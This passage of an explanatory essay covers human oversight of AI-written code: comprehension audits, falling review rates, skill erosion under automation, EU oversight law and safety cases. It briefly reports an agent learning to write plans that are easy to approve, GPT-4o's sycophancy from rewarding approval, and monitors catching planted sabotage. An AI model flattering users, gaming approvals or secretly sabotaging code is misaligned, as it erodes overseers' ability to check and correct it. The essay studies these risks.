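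In the other case, an engineer got a strange result, reran the test and reported the second result. The engineer never found the cause and, when pressed, can't justify discarding the first result. The team passes, because the audit counts this as poor scientific judgement by someone who knows what was done. But finding the cause of a failure is one of the abilities that make up understanding, so another auditor could reasonably have marked the same answers as a gap.

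### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick contributions at random. Each audit has a 1 − *f* chance of passing, and the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 16 audits have a 98.998% chance of finding a failure, so the auditors need 17 to reach 99%.

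| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues give the figures for 5% and above, and the first row follows from the same formula. The formula assumes that auditors recognize every gap. If they miss half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 35 audits. Even after 17 passes in a row, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail.

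Audits on this scale could reveal that many of a company's staff no longer understand their work, but they would probably miss a single dangerous gap in understanding. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some contributions because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while reviewers comment less. The auditors would still need to pick others at random to tell whether understanding was improving or declining across the company.

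### Human review in open-source AI projects

To see whether people are paying less attention to code, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

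Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap depends on the counting method. Counting every pull request equally, which lets a few very busy projects dominate the result, gave 78.5% without AI and 70.4% with it in April 2026. Weighting each project based on its number of active contributors gave 77.5% and 78.0%. So where most contributors work, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review.

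Reviewers did comment less per line of code. In early 2024 they wrote about four comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026 they wrote about 1.8 on code without detected AI and 1.4 on code with it. The total number of comments may still have held steady or risen, because there was so much more code. That is the pattern He and colleagues found at the company that doubled its output.

The fall in comments is large, but its cause is unclear. It was almost as steep for code with no sign of AI, perhaps because much of that code was also AI-written, or because automatic reviewers were pointing out small mistakes. People can also read a change closely and have nothing to say about it. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter got much less review, with the share falling below 30%. Among active projects followed throughout, the share fell less, to a typical 40%, so part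 of the overall fall came from new projects entering the data.

### Cost, cramming and independence

No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two auditors conduct 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate with 99% confidence would occupy about eight full-time auditors for three months. A leading AI company could easily pay for this, though it might struggle to find enough outsiders with the right expertise. Halting releases would be a greater burden than the audits themselves. A company that halts a release while its competitors carry on will be tempted to relax the standard. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy would be outside rules that bind all the companies.

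Teams might also try to cheat by cramming. The short notice makes this harder, and if engineers study all their code because any of it might be audited, the audits have achieved their purpose even before they take place. A more serious danger is that auditors go easy on the company that pays them or gives them access, as the rating agencies had reason to do with the banks. The best protection would be a law that requires audits and doesn't let companies choose their auditors.

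A pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the exam misses gaps in their understanding. Auditors could tell which by also examining people known not to understand a contribution, such as engineers from another team who have had a day to read about it. If they pass too, the exam is too easy.

### The ironies of automation

An audit can establish what a team understands today, but overseeing a machine may erode the understanding that oversight requires. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft. She considered plants that run themselves until something goes wrong, when a human operator has to take over.

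Designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, and then leave those operators with the tasks the designers could not automate. Taking over in an emergency requires more skill than normal work, but the operators now get less practice. Their knowledge fades too, because people build this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn those skills.

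Watching the machine does little to help. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention to a display that barely changes for more than about half an hour. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators can, they have no good way to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

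Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. A company could use this preference for manual control by letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or it could train them on a simulator. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late. The Post Office's corrections similarly hid the Dalmellington bug.

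Programmers seldom need to react as fast as Bainbridge's operators, because they can often withdraw a faulty version and take a day to think. But they still need to be able to diagnose faults, and that skill also depends on practice.

### Keeping the ability to check

Several researchers applied Bainbridge's argument to AI in 2026. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every job of overseeing AI has a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person must understand to do it properly. The person must be able to find mistakes in answers that sound plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Excelling at one of these does not make up for being unable to do another. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest tests such as diagnosing a planted bug without AI.

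They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They have no measurements of this, and the experiments on AI-written code found differences of degree. The collapse may look sudden to a company simply because nobody notices the gradual loss until an emergency. Their practical warnings are more convincing. If an engineer must type a reason for every approval but earns a bonus for speed, the reasons will soon all look alike. And if a company can't keep its staff above the threshold, it should automate less, change the job or make someone else responsible, instead of blaming people for what they can't control.

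Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers treat these approvals as signs of success and train on them, an agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve instead of good plans. An update to GPT-4o went wrong in a similar way when OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked.

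One proposed remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. This is cheap and gives a result within days. Airports already do it by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Reviewers can defeat the test only if the planted errors look different from real ones. The test also lets managers watch their staff closely, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that managers would use the results to judge performance.

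The evidence that overseeing AI weakens people's skills is still thin. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, followed doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After AI was introduced, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports several criticisms of the study: the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. It also cites large reviews in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

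An organization may sensibly decide to let its staff's skills decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organization whose staff check work with the help of an automatic checker. The organization pays for practice only while it prevents enough errors to justify the cost. With a fairly weak checker, the organization catches 86.8% of errors, and still catches 75.0% when the checker first breaks down. With a strong checker, the organization catches 99.3%, but staff skill adds so little that it stops paying for practice, and it catches only 21.5% when the checker breaks down.

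These numbers come from a model, in which the strong checker is still better on average. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, the organization misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. The danger comes mainly at the start of a breakdown, before staff have relearned their skills. If the work can wait, the organization could stop until the checker is running again. It could also flag more cases as suspicious. If it accepted false alarms on 20% of the good work instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a breakdown.

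Retraining staff after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose a task needs a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their remaining skill each month, and retraining takes effect in the fourth month after the month of the failure. Staff who start at 1 when the checker fails will be at 0.9 a month later. To stay at or above 1 through the month of the failure and the next three, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

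The law requires practice in some industries. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A software company could require engineers to diagnose a certain number of faults each quarter without AI. This would reduce output somewhat, and people might pick easy faults, so the company would also have to test its engineers. Gan and Gan report that American regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the regulator lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so.

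### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

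Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not generally require a company to understand the code its agents write.

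Even where the duty applies, people may be unable to carry it out. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Research on how people use such algorithms suggested that they often can't do what the policies ask, because they accept bad advice and often make decisions worse when they overrule an algorithm. Green argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to the person overseeing it.

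Green proposed requiring government agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that their plan for human oversight works. Article 14 requires only that designers make oversight possible, and Gan and Gan point out that neither article explains how staff are to stay competent when AI does the routine work. An organization could test whether its oversight works by giving overseers cases with known errors and counting how many they catch with and without the system's advice.

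### Safety cases and outside testing

A company can also try to show that a system is safe without testing what its staff understand. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers do this using a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. An AI company might claim, for example, that a model can't secretly sabotage the code it writes. It would support the claim with tests of the model's abilities, records of how often monitors caught planted sabotage, and reasons to think the tests cover the ways sabotage could happen.

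OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. It was still developing a framework for these practices. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after public release. Evidence that such safeguards work could go into a safety case.

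Safety cases have a long record in other industries, including a serious failure. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A safety case, like a specification, can omit something important, and only someone who understands the system would notice. Writing a safety case also takes time, and an AI company would have to revise it whenever the model changed enough to undermine the argument.

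Outside testing is further along. Companies already let independent evaluators examine their models, and OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' assumptions, and they can find a dangerous behaviour without knowing what causes it. But a short test can miss behaviour that would appear over a year of use, a company can train its model to do well on tests it knows about, and evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticize it.

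These tests and the comprehension audits would catch different faults. An outsider who chatted with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have noticed the flattery, even if OpenAI's engineers understood every line of their training code. An outsider who tested the model that the fictional team's program promoted might find nothing wrong and never learn that it came from an unfinished run. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers their independence and access to the system but does not require access to the underlying code or the people who wrote it. A more demanding proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues would let auditors stay for months and interview staff about how the company works, but not test whether the staff understand what they built.

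Tests that a company arranges only for a public release can also come too late. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. By the time outsiders test such a model, it may already have written part of the code for its successor.
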